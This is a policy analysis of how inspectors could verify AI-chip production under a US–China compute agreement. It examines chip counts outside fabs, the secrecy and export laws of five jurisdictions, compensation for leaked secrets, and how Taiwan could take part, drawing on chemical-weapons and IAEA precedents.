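Each government needs confidence in the other's count, and it might get this without seeing the same rooms. The best argument for keeping inspectors out of the fabs is that the finished product is easier to identify than a wafer and reveals less about how the logic fab made it.

Inspectors could count chips as they left the packaging plants. By then, an AI processor has its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and inspectors could record its serial number without entering the building, which would protect bonding and stacking methods that a Chinese competitor might want. The count would miss any dies sent from a fab to a secret packaging plant, which would be easier to hide than a fab. Counting HBM as it left the memory plants would help, but it would miss AI chips that use ordinary memory, which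 are usually slower for large models.

Inspectors could also count chips in data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each country declare its chips and that inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors ask to see 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This would not expose the fabs' secrets, but Google and Huawei would have to let inspectors near their AI systems.

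The sample covers only declared chips, so inspectors would still want a production count. Scher and Thiergart warn that stolen or lost chips would be hard to find because they look much like other computer parts from a distance. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) simulated large smuggling operations and found that they could obtain anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, though it stressed how uncertain this was.

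Neutral inspectors from countries with no chip industry would have less reason to help CXMT or Intel, and Chinese and American intelligence services would have less influence over who was hired. But neutral inspectors would need nearly the same access, and those who understood chipmaking would probably have worked for a chipmaker or one of its suppliers. Washington and Beijing would also have to trust other people's reports, whereas at Votkinsk the Americans made the measurements themselves.

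Under an audited data exchange, companies would give their production and shipping records to an outside auditor, who would compare them and report any mismatch. This could cover every fab without anyone entering one. The auditor would miss wafers that both the fab and its suppliers had left out of their records. American officials would doubt records from companies that Beijing can pressure, and Beijing could doubt TSMC's records because TSMC depends on Washington.

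Together, these substitutes would make large violations difficult. A violator would have to falsify a fab's records, divert HBM, package the chips in secret and run them in a hidden data centre. Baker counts at least five layers of checks against the use of many AI chips at undeclared sites, and tentatively judges the whole system highly reliable. But that system includes inspections and instruments inside fabs, so the judgement does not show that the substitutes would be enough alone.

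If an agreement could tolerate a few tens of thousands of missing chips, checks at packaging plants, HBM plants and data centres might be enough, with managed access to a fab only when the figures disagreed. Under the MIRI draft, 6,000 hidden chips could matter, and it is hard to see how inspectors could rule that out from outside the fab. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, so governments could begin with checks outside the fab and ask for more access later.

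China might insist on inspectors at the gates of TSMC's fabs even if counts at packaging plants gave it the same information. The United States admitted Soviet inspectors to Magna even though it made no missile there that they might have confused with a banned one. Inspectors outside a fab in Tainan might likewise be worth having if their presence persuaded Beijing to accept inspectors outside SMIC's fabs.

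## What the law of each country would have to allow

In Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and China, people can go to prison for passing a chipmaker's secrets to foreigners without permission. The five countries differ in who can give permission and how far a treaty could replace that permission.

| Jurisdiction | Main laws in 2026 | Who can permit access | Rank of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
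| Taiwan | National Security Act; Trade Secrets Act | The owner of the secret | Equal to a statute, if the legislature approves it |
| South Korea | Industrial technology protection act; strategic industries act | The industry minister, after a committee review | Equal to a statute |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act; Unfair Competition Prevention Act; economic security acts of 2022 and 2024 | The economy ministry for controlled technology; the owner for other secrets | Above statutes on the usual reading, below the constitution |
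| United States | Export Control Reform Act; Economic Espionage Act; the Constitution | The Commerce Department for technology; the owner or a judge for entry | Equal to a federal statute, below the Constitution |
| China | State Secrets Law; Data Security Law; Counter-Espionage Law | Secrecy, data and industry authorities | The constitution does not settle it |

When a treaty ranks equally with a statute, the later of the two usually prevails. But a treaty rarely has enough detail for a judge or a factory manager to apply, so each country would probably need a new law as well.

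### Taiwan

Taiwan's legislature added economic espionage to the National Security Act in 2022. The offence took effect in December 2023 and carries up to 12 years in prison, Taipei Times reported. It protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies" from anyone acting for a foreign country, mainland China or a body that either controls. The government's first list of 22 such technologies includes chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and below, and some kinds of packaging, according to *Taiwan to ban 22 national core key technologies from illegal outflow* (Chuang and Lin). The list therefore covers most of TSMC's work on AI chips.

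Under Article 3 of the act, a person commits the offence only by obtaining a secret through theft, fraud, threats or other improper means, or by copying, using or disclosing it without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. If TSMC authorised an inspector to learn how many wafers left a fab, telling him the number would probably be lawful. If he then photographed a recipe, the written limits on his access would help prove that he had broken the law.

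Prosecutor Liu Yi-chun complained in the Taipei Times that convictions would be difficult because the information must be both a trade secret and part of a core technology. Her complaint suggests that inspectors could learn some things, such as a monthly wafer count, at little legal risk, because the count may be a secret without being part of a chipmaking process.

TSMC could not authorise everything alone. It holds design files that belong to Nvidia and AMD, so an inspector who compared dies with designs would need those customers' consent or a law that removed the need for it. Taiwan's government would also have a say in whether the inspectorate could send Taiwanese experts to SMIC. According to Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) in *Investing In... 2026*, people who have recently worked on certain government-funded projects in core technologies may need approval before they enter mainland China.

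### South Korea

In South Korea the government has a much larger role. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the main law as the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023). A company that developed a "national core technology" with state research money needs the industry minister's approval to export it. A company that developed one with only its own money must report the export in advance, and the minister can stop it on national security grounds. A committee of up to 25 people, including a nominee of an intelligence agency, reviews these decisions.

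According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, owners of technologies on a second list, which includes advanced DRAM, always need approval, regardless of where the money came from.

It is less clear when an inspection would count as an export. Shin & Kim list what the ministry treats as an export, including giving technical documents to a foreign government for certification and producing core technology as evidence in a foreign court. The list ends with a catch-all for any other method. Letting an inspector read SK Hynix's production database would almost certainly count, while letting one count boxes at the gate might not.

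In July 2025, South Korea raised the maximum fine for leaking national core technology from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.8 million), according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). Prosecutors also no longer have to prove that an offender wanted the technology to be used abroad, only that he knew it would be. An engineer who explained a failed bonding step to a Chinese inspector might therefore worry about prosecution even if he had no wish to help CXMT.

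Even officials would need permission to pass on what inspectors found. State bodies may disclose information about core technologies only if harm is unlikely, and they must first consult the people affected and send the case to the committee. The National Assembly could write an exception for the inspectorate. Without one, the minister might have to approve monitoring for each fab or even each visit, and Seoul could block monitoring it had already promised to accept.

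### Japan

The most important Japanese plant is Micron's in Hiroshima. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, anyone who gives controlled technology to a non-resident needs a licence from the economy ministry, even if the transfer happens inside Japan. Since 2022 the ministry has also applied the rule to some residents under strong foreign influence, so Beijing could not avoid it by appointing as a monitor a Chinese engineer who lived in Japan and took instructions from the Chinese government.

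Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act punishes theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, but only if the person sought improper gain or meant to harm the owner. A Micron employee who answered an inspector's questions because the law required it would therefore face little risk of punishment.

Japan's two economic security acts matter less than their names suggest. The 2022 act mainly protects supplies and infrastructure, supports research and keeps some patent applications secret. The 2024 act, in force since May 2025, created security clearances for people who handle sensitive economic information that the government holds. Tokyo could probably use the 2024 act to classify inspectors' reports on Micron's output, though it does not cover Micron's recipes themselves.

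To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, Japan's Diet passed an act in 1995 that lets international inspectors enter company sites with Japanese officials present. Japanese lawyers also usually rank treaties above statutes, so Japan would probably have less legal difficulty than South Korea or Taiwan.

### The United States: licences, warrants and the Senate

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls technology as well as goods. If a Chinese inspector in Arizona learned controlled technology from a document, a conversation or a close look at a machine, the department would treat this as an export to China under its deemed-export rule. Seeing a machine doesn't count as an export if it reveals no controlled technology, so covering equipment would have legal as well as practical value. The department can license inspectors or change its regulations without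 a vote in Congress, and it already has an exception for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The US Constitution is a greater obstacle, because a treaty cannot override its protections. The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. An administrative warrant is enough. To get one, officials must show that they chose the site under a reasonable plan, but they do not need evidence of a crime. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that trade secrets can be property.

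A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president could instead ask both houses for an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, or 60 votes if opponents filibuster. But in its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the U.S. Senate (1997) said it intended to consider agreements that limit arms in a militarily significant way only as treaties. Lawyers could dispute whether AI chips are armaments, but many senators would probably insist on a treaty either way.

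### How the United States opened its chemical plants

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the treaty needed. Senators kept 28 conditions and removed five others that would have stopped the president from ratifying it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

Two of the five would matter again in a debate on chips. One, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), would have made the United States wait to join until China, Iran, North Korea and several others had joined. Another would have barred all inspectors from countries that had supported terrorism or broken American non-proliferation law. An opponent argued in the Congressional Record that a ban was "almost certain to provoke reciprocity", because other countries would reject every American inspector in return. The United States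 could already refuse individual inspectors. If senators barred all Chinese inspectors from American fabs, Beijing would have little reason to admit Americans to SMIC.

The conditions that survived kept much of American law in place. The president had to certify that the convention did not require weaker export controls and that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. A similar rule for fabs would stop inspectors from sending a suspicious die to a neutral laboratory in another country.

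Congress set the US procedure for chemical weapons inspections in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. When the inspectorate announces a routine visit, officials send the owner written notice, within six hours if possible, and ask for consent. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". A judge must then promptly issue an administrative warrant if officials swear that the visit follows the convention's rules. An FBI agent accompanies every team. Staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies don't fear being inspected for something else.

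Challenge inspections are harder to arrange. If the owner refuses one, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. But a challenge inspection is often meant to find out whether a suspicion is justified. Satellite pictures and 2,000 missing wafers, for example, might worry an inspectorate but not amount to probable cause.

Congress designed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act for short visits, so a chip inspectorate would need different rules. Under the act, inspectors may not see research data, pricing data or sales data other than shipments unless the convention requires it. They also may not search staff leaving the site or their private cars, although the wafers for 6,000 AI dies would fit in the boot of a car. Officials can get a warrant to inspect an ordinary chemical plant only while routine inspections of such plants stay within 20 a year nationwide,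 whereas inspectors at the gate of a fab would work every day.

The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, pointed out that this directly contradicts the convention and could encourage other countries to choose which inspections to accept. If a chip law contained the same clause, China would presumably demand the same right for SMIC, and either government could then halt monitoring whenever it wanted.

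Levy expected nearly seven years to pass between the signing of the convention in 1993 and the first American declaration of industrial sites. Meanwhile, European governments complained that their countries had hosted close to 60 per cent of industrial inspections in 1998. An agreement on chips could avoid this complaint by starting monitoring in both countries on the same date, once both had passed their laws. But if the delay were similar, many of the AI chips in use at signing would be obsolete before monitoring began.

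Levy gives the American chemical industry much of the credit for Senate approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Industry representatives had helped shape the convention since the 1970s and had hosted trial inspections. Drug companies had a worse experience in the early 1990s, when the US government gave Russian delegations wide access to two commercial sites despite the industry's concerns. No leak seems to have followed, but the companies concluded that they could not rely on the government to protect their secrets. TSMC and Micron have not taken part in any known trial inspection of this kind.

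### China

Chinese law would put inspectors and staff at greater risk because it is less clear what counts as secret. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, obtaining even unclassified documents or data for a foreign organisation can be espionage if they relate to national security and interests. SMIC's list of suppliers could easily qualify, since the US could use it to choose its next sanctions targets. People who illegally give state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can face life in prison, or the death penalty if the harm is especially grave.

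Inspectors would probably have immunity, but an engineer at SMIC who talked to them would not unless Beijing granted it. In 2023 Chinese security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that connected paying clients with industry experts, and state television accused it of helping foreigners obtain secrets. An engineer who remembered the raid might tell an inspector as little as possible. Scher and colleagues count whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden AI chips. In China, someone who reported a secret production line to foreign inspectors could go to prison, so whistleblowing would be of little use unless the law changed.

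Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, companies must pass a security assessment before they send records classed as "important data" abroad, and they need official approval to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. It is unclear whether a joint inspectorate would count as such an agency. Chinese authorities are supposed to handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, which is close to what Beijing might want for fabs.

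Beijing has relaxed its secrecy rules for American inspectors before. For years it kept the American audit regulator from inspecting the accountants of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the accountants' files might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the inspections remained blocked. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reading files and interviewing staff. That December, the American regulator announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. China's securities regulator stressed that the terms bound both sides equally.

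Audit files are less sensitive than SMIC's production records, and the inspectors worked in Hong Kong, not on the mainland. Washington also had a strong threat. Even so, the audit inspections suggest that Chinese secrecy law is not the main obstacle. The legislature's standing committee can ratify a treaty that conflicts with existing statutes, and it can amend those statutes. If the leadership wanted to admit inspectors, the committee would probably make it legal.

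### Plants that foreign companies own

A legal duty can apply to every plant in a country, whoever owns it, or to a company's plants at home and abroad. Inspectors' access depends on a plant's location, because only the host government can lawfully make the plant admit them. Secrecy and export laws, however, often apply to a company or its technology even abroad.

TSMC's fabs in Arizona are a fairly simple case. The US government could open them to inspectors under a law like the 1998 one, which applies to anyone located in the United States, and TSMC could demand a warrant and claim compensation just as Intel could. Taiwan would not have to consent. But if inspectors in Phoenix asked for process files from Hsinchu, Taiwanese law would still apply to the employee who sent them.

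Micron is an American company, but inspectors could enter its plants in Taichung and Hiroshima only if Taiwan and Japan allowed it, so Washington could not promise China access. Washington could order Micron's head office in Idaho to report what the plants made, and inspectors could compare those figures with the plants' own. The chemical weapons law that Congress passed in 1998 requires people and companies located in the United States to keep records, while its ban on the weapons also covers American nationals abroad.

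China could admit inspectors to Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi without asking the South Korean government. Neither plant makes high-bandwidth memory, so the visits would add little to a count of AI chips. China might still offer the visits as an early concession, since the secrets at risk would belong mostly to South Korean companies.

South Korea would probably object. Its guidelines require a foreign affiliate that received core technology with approval to get approval again before passing it to a new plant abroad. Giving the technology to inspectors could also require approval, and Samsung's managers might then have to choose between obeying a Chinese order to disclose it and obeying a South Korean ban. The plants also depend on American equipment. The United States ended their standing permission to import it at the end of 2025 and replaced that permission with yearly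 licences, which lets it put pressure on both companies.

American export law also applies in Taiwan. The manual for an American etching machine might contain controlled technology, so TSMC could need a licence from Washington to show it to a Chinese inspector in Tainan. Dutch rules might cover some of ASML's documents. The host government's consent would therefore let inspectors into the plant, but would not always let them see the records they wanted. The parties could solve this by agreeing to suspend their own secrecy and export laws for a fixed list of information, wherever the plant was. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to make the same promise, even if only the United States and China had negotiated the agreement.

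### Who pays if a secret leaks

For chemical plants, the 1998 act lets a company sue the United States if an international inspector reveals its secrets, and the government cannot claim immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which officials try to obtain redress by diplomacy and other means. It must then produce enough evidence that the leak came from the inspection, and the government then has to disprove the claim. Judges may consider whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

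This would be hard to apply to chips. Suppose inspectors visited SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana, and two years later CXMT began bonding memory dies in a similar way. The timing would help SK Hynix in court, but CXMT might have learned the method by hiring an engineer or taking apart a finished stack, and SK Hynix might not know how CXMT learned it.

The American government pays first and then tries to recover the money. It can sue the inspector's home country if that country directed the leak and refuses to pay. The American government must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped, and for at least five years on any foreign government that knowingly helped, although the president can waive the sanctions on governments. These penalties would do little to deter China. They include bans on arms sales and controlled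 exports, but the United States has refused to sell China arms since 1989 and already blocks many controlled exports to it.

An inspectorate could not cover a large loss itself. Prosecutors say the CXMT leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.7 billion) in sales in 2024. That is about 57 times the OPCW's average annual budget in its early years, which Levy puts at $65 million. The U.S. Senate required Washington to withhold half its contribution if the OPCW neither waived a leaker's immunity nor settled the matter. The contribution was initially capped at $25 million, so the penalty could not have exceeded $12.5 million a year.

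South Korea, Japan and Taiwan are not known to have a compensation scheme for chip inspections. Without one, SK Hynix might have to sue after a leak, either against an inspector who has immunity or against a Chinese company in a Chinese court. The parties could pay into a fund before the first inspection, or each could promise to pay for leaks by its own nationals, though proving who was responsible would still be difficult. If they followed the American model and made the host government pay first, Seoul could owe SK Hynix billions of dollars.

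## How Taiwan could take part

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic chips in Taiwan, which the People's Republic of China claims but has never governed. Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan's government. It has no seat at the United Nations and cannot join most arms control treaties, so the United States and China could not simply ask it to sign a compute agreement. But without access to TSMC's factories in Hsinchu and Tainan, inspectors would have no production record for most of Nvidia's chips, and China would have little reason to open SMIC's factories to inspection.

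Nuclear inspections in Taiwan offer a precedent for working around this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for more than half a century, even though Taiwan lost its place in the agency in 1971. Chip factory monitoring would differ because the nuclear inspectors did not work for the Chinese government, which did not request those inspections.

### What Beijing, Taipei and Washington say about Taiwan's status

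Beijing holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the People's Republic is China's only legal government. Beijing tolerates Taiwan in international bodies only on terms it has agreed to, and under a name that does not suggest a state.

Beijing relies heavily on Resolution 2758, in which the United Nations General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic. The government of the Republic of China, which retreated to Taipei in 1949 after losing the civil war, had represented China there until 25 October 1971, according to a United Nations note on treaty signatures. The resolution does not mention Taiwan. Beijing says it settled the island's status, while Taipei says it settled only who represents China.

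President Lai Ching-te says that the Republic of China and the People's Republic "are not subordinate to each other" and that Beijing has no right to represent Taiwan. The largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, is more willing to talk to Beijing and to refer to "one China", but it does not accept rule by the People's Republic either.

Washington recognises the People's Republic. It "acknowledges" but has not endorsed the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, provides for "commercial, cultural, and other relations" with "the people on Taiwan". In practice, Washington and Taipei sign agreements through offices that are not formally embassies. In 1982 the United States gave Taiwan six assurances, including one that it would not press Taipei to negotiate with Beijing. A president who told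 Taipei to admit Chinese inspectors would come close to breaking that promise.

### The nuclear agreements of 1964, 1969 and 1971

The United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and fuel under a 1955 agreement, and at first checked for itself that Taiwan used them peacefully. On 21 September 1964, the two governments and the IAEA signed a three-party agreement that handed this work to the agency (IAEA, INFCIRC/72, *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*). A new three-party agreement replaced it on 6 December 1971 (IAEA, INFCIRC/158, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement*, 1972).

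The text of INFCIRC/158 shows that the agreement dates from 1971. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013), hosted by NTI, gives this date. *IAEA* (2025), by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, gives 1964, which is the date of the earlier agreement. The *Inventory* wrongly describes INFCIRC/158 as a promise to keep obeying the NPT. The text does not mention the NPT, and the agreement's legal basis is the 1955 agreement on American supplies.

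A separate agreement between only the IAEA and Taipei covered Canada's supplies. They signed it on 13 October 1969 for a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from a Canadian company (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, INFCIRC/133, 1969).

The three-party agreement of 1971 uses lists to determine what the agency inspects. When American equipment or fuel reached Taiwan, both governments were to notify the agency, normally within two weeks, and the agency had 30 days to list the item or explain why it could not inspect it. Any plant that contained listed equipment also came under inspection for as long as the equipment stayed there. The United States had its own list for nuclear material that came back from Taiwan, so on paper it also accepted inspection.

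The United States suspended its own right to inspect the listed items. If the agency could no longer inspect them, the items would come off the list and the United States could inspect them again. Any of the three parties could leave on six months' notice, but plutonium already made in Taiwan would stay under inspection until the agency released it.

A chip agreement could borrow the rule about equipment. Every advanced fab in Taiwan contains American machines. If the United States made inspection a condition of supplying and servicing them, inspectors' access would be based on the machines, so nobody would have to decide whether Taiwan was a state.

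### How the inspections outlasted the loss of China's seat

Taipei signed the 1971 agreement six weeks after it lost the UN seat. Three days later, the IAEA's Board of Governors recognised Beijing as China's representative in the agency. Romania, a communist state on good terms with Beijing, had proposed the resolution, and its diplomats reported home on what happened next. They thought the inspections illegitimate, so their accounts of the agency's motives are not neutral.

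The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported in March that the agency's staff had delayed circulating the new agreement until after a Board meeting so that the Board would not debate it. The agency's lawyers held that agreements signed before the resolution stayed valid unless the Board decided otherwise. The staff would treat a lack of objections to the published text as permission to inspect.

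Director-General Sigvard Eklund wanted to go to Beijing to discuss the matter. *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reported that the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. In September, Popescu (1972) reported that Eklund felt obliged to check the Canadian reactor as long as the agreements were in force.

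The inspection was scheduled for 23 to 25 October 1972, led by the American head of the IAEA's Far East section. *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reports that Canada, the reactor's supplier, had asked for the inspection, and that a Canadian diplomat hoped to persuade Beijing that it also served China's security. The argument had some merit, because the reactor could soon produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, although the visit found "nothing worrying" (Romanian Embassy in Vienna, 1972). The IAEA estimates that eight kilograms is enough for a bomb.

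Beijing was not persuaded, and told Canada that it rejected any further contact between the agency and Taiwan, including inspections, according to Aninoiu. But it had not taken up its place in the agency and showed no sign of wanting to. Romania's deputy foreign minister, Ecobescu (1972), in *Proposal from Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu to Minister of Foreign Affairs*, therefore advised against any action on the inspections beyond keeping Beijing informed. The inspections survived partly because Beijing, which objected to them most, was not taking part in the agency.

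China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and has sat on its Board since, according to the agency's *Country Factsheets*. By then, China had reached an understanding with the United States about future inspections in Taiwan. The CIA's *China's Entry into the IAEA* (1983) warned that Beijing might try to reinterpret that understanding, but the inspections continued. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the agency's stronger modern rules through an exchange of letters, and its regulator says it now receives both routine and unannounced inspections. The 1998 arrangement is a better precedent for chips than 1971, because Beijing was on the Board and Taipei took on new duties without signing a new treaty.

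The names used for Taiwan were a compromise. Taipei signed the IAEA agreement in 1971 as the Government of the Republic of China. On its website, the IAEA keeps that name in the agreement's title but files the document under "China", and its annual reports on inspections use "Taiwan, China". Taipei dislikes this last name but still admits the inspectors.

Taiwan's record on compliance is less reassuring, because it pursued nuclear weapons research in secret while the inspections were going on. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA, and in 1988 the United States pressured Taiwan into shutting the Canadian reactor. The inspections were therefore backed by American intelligence and by pressure from an ally that Taiwan depended on for its defence. Beijing would probably not be content to rely on either in a chip agreement.

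### Chemical weapons and the World Trade Organization

Taiwan has fared worse under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which only states can join. The convention's inspectors do not visit Taiwan, regardless of what Taipei promises. Since April 2000, the convention has barred members from trading chemicals on its second list with non-members. One of these is thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. Members can export chemicals on the third list to non-members only with a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. Taiwanese companies therefore face penalties meant for governments that refuse to join. The lists cover a small part of the chemical trade, so the cost to Taiwan's economy has probably been modest.

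A similar rule for chips would be far more serious. Under the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips, or the plants that could make them, without supervision. There is also a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the parties. If Taiwan could not become a party, ASML might be unable to send TSMC a new machine, and TSMC might have to stop making AI chips. The agreement would need a clause that treated Taiwan as a party for these purposes.

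The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a model for Taiwan's participation. Any state can join, as can any "separate customs territory" that runs its own external trade. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or "Chinese Taipei" for short. Beijing had joined three weeks earlier, which let it say that China had entered first. Hong Kong is a member on the same legal basis, so membership does not imply statehood. Taiwan still has its own seat and can bring its own complaints.

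A compute agreement could likewise admit any territory that controls its own chip production and exports. This would help with counting chips as well as with diplomacy. If the agreement capped each country's output, and Taiwan were formally part of China, TSMC's chips would count against China's share, which neither Washington nor Beijing would want. The WTO avoids this kind of problem by keeping separate trade figures for Taiwan.

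The WTO model has weaknesses. Beijing accepted Taiwan's entry when relations were different and it badly wanted to join the WTO itself. WTO members also do not send inspectors into one another's factories. If Taiwan had a seat as a customs territory, it would expect a vote on how inspectors treated TSMC, but the two-member council in the MIRI draft would not give it one.

The IAEA is less likely to offer Taiwan full membership. Its statute refers to members as "states", according to an article that favoured a role for Taipei (Defense One, 2020). Even so, Taiwan's experience with the IAEA suggests that inspection matters more than membership.

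### MIRI's proposal, and what is different about chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Taiwan complicates their plan and propose copying the nuclear arrangement. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to routine inspections, challenge inspections or both. It could also enter a formal arrangement like the three-party one with the United States and the IAEA. They discuss the idea in two short passages and do not say who would sign or whom the inspectors would represent.

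That second omission matters a great deal because the MIRI draft gives the United States and China a more direct role than IAEA members have. IAEA inspectors report to the agency, and China learns only what the agency tells its members. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries carry out their own verification in parallel, and medium-sized training runs need written approval from on-site inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC." If Taiwan accepted the same rules as everyone else, an official from Beijing could decide whether a company in Taipei may train an AI model.

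The draft leaves the monitoring methods at the fabs to an annex, so it does not require Chinese officials there. But China would be joining largely to learn what TSMC makes, and it might not trust a third party's report. A count of TSMC's wafers would be useless to Beijing unless Beijing believed it, whereas the nuclear inspections protected Beijing from a Taiwanese bomb whether or not it trusted the inspectors.

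The IAEA also benefited from continuity, because its lawyers could say in 1972 that they were only carrying out agreements already in force. A chip inspectorate would have no existing agreements to carry out. Someone would have to sign a first agreement with Taipei while Beijing was a participant, and under the MIRI draft Beijing could veto the technical body's decision to sign.

On the other hand, Beijing would want inspections of TSMC, whereas it wanted nothing from the inspections of 1972 and had little to lose by denouncing them. An argument over names would therefore work against its own interests. This may be the best reason to hope for a compromise, though Beijing might also see the negotiations as a chance to establish that foreigners need its permission to deal with Taiwan.

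Taipei would also worry that the draft lets parties act against dangerous AI development anywhere, first with sanctions and then, if those fail, by other means of disruption. Taiwan would need a firm guarantee that Beijing could not use a dispute about missing wafers to justify a blockade.

### Taiwan's rules on agreements and visitors

A special 1992 law on relations between the "Taiwan Area" and the "Mainland Area" governs Taiwan's dealings with China. Officials, companies and private individuals need the government's authorisation to sign agreements with Chinese bodies on matters involving Taiwan's public authority or political questions. Agreements that require changes to Taiwanese law go to the legislature.

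Since 2019, agreements on political matters have faced much higher barriers. The legislature must approve the plan before talks begin, with three-quarters of its members present and three-quarters of those present voting in favour. It must approve the result by the same margin, and then more than half of all eligible voters must support it in a referendum. At 60 per cent turnout, more than 83 per cent of those voting would have to vote yes. An agreement with Beijing to admit its inspectors might well count as political, and it would then have almost no chance of approval.

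Even ordinary economic agreements with China can fail in Taiwan. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to stop a deal with China on trade in services, and the deal never took effect. Taipei would therefore have a strong reason to sign a monitoring agreement with an international body or the United States, because that would keep the agreement outside the rules on dealings with the mainland.

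Taiwan and China have one modest precedent for direct cooperation on a sensitive technology. In 2011 their semi-official bodies signed an agreement on nuclear power plant safety, which covered exchanges of information and warnings about accidents. But Beijing cut off official contacts in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president from the Democratic Progressive Party, to which Lai also belongs.

Chinese citizens also need a permit to enter Taiwan, and the authorities may refuse one to anybody who holds a post in the Communist Party, the army or the government, which would include nearly anyone Beijing is likely to send. Taiwan could exempt inspectors by law, but a future legislature could repeal the exemption. Taiwan's law on technology secrets would apply to inspectors with or without it.

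### Spies and missiles

Taipei would see a Chinese inspector as the representative of a government that threatens to take the island by force. In March 2025 President Lai called China a "foreign hostile force", a term from Taiwan's law against infiltration. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 64 people prosecuted for spying for China in 2024, up from 48 the year before. Many were serving or retired soldiers, so the figures are weak evidence about spying in chip factories, but they help explain why few Taiwanese politicians would defend a permanent Chinese office in Hsinchu.

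Satellite images already show the Chinese army where the fabs are. Inspectors who watched a gate for months could learn more useful things, such as which power lines and gas suppliers a fab depends on, how long its stocks last, and when its most important engineers come and go. China could use this information to choose where to strike if it wanted to stop production without destroying the buildings.

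China might instead want to capture the fabs in working order. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded. Inspectors inside the cleanroom might learn how such a shutdown worked and whether engineers could reverse it. Inspectors at the gate probably could not, so Taipei has a reason beyond protecting trade secrets to prefer portal monitoring.

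Some of these fears apply to any inspector who reports to Beijing, whatever their nationality. If a Singaporean inspector sent raw delivery data to a joint database, the Chinese army would learn as much as it would from a Chinese inspector. Taipei would therefore have to restrict the data that leaves the island as well as the inspectors it admits.

### Five ways to admit inspectors

Each possible arrangement gives somebody a veto and has some implication for Taiwan's status.

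| Arrangement | Who could refuse | What it implies about sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Taipei, Washington and an inspectorate | Any of the three; Beijing too, if it has a veto over the inspectorate | Taiwan can make binding commitments abroad, though not necessarily as a state |
| Unilateral declaration by Taipei | Taipei, which could also withdraw it; the inspectorate, by not coming | Taiwan decides for itself; others need not comment |
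| Contract with TSMC | TSMC, its customers, Taipei, and Washington through export controls | Very little, as long as the other party is not the Chinese government |
| Beijing's consent on Taiwan's behalf | Taipei, which controls the buildings | Taiwan is part of the People's Republic |
| Inspectors from third countries | Taipei, for each person; Washington and Beijing, by rejecting their findings | Nothing in itself; it needs one of the other arrangements |

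An agreement among Taipei, Washington and the inspectorate would be the closest to the nuclear model and the most durable. Washington could back it with its power over TSMC's machines, as it once backed the nuclear agreement with its power over nuclear fuel. But China would gain nothing if American rights revived when the inspectors left, so Beijing would probably want a promise that if monitoring stopped at TSMC, it could stop at SMIC as well.

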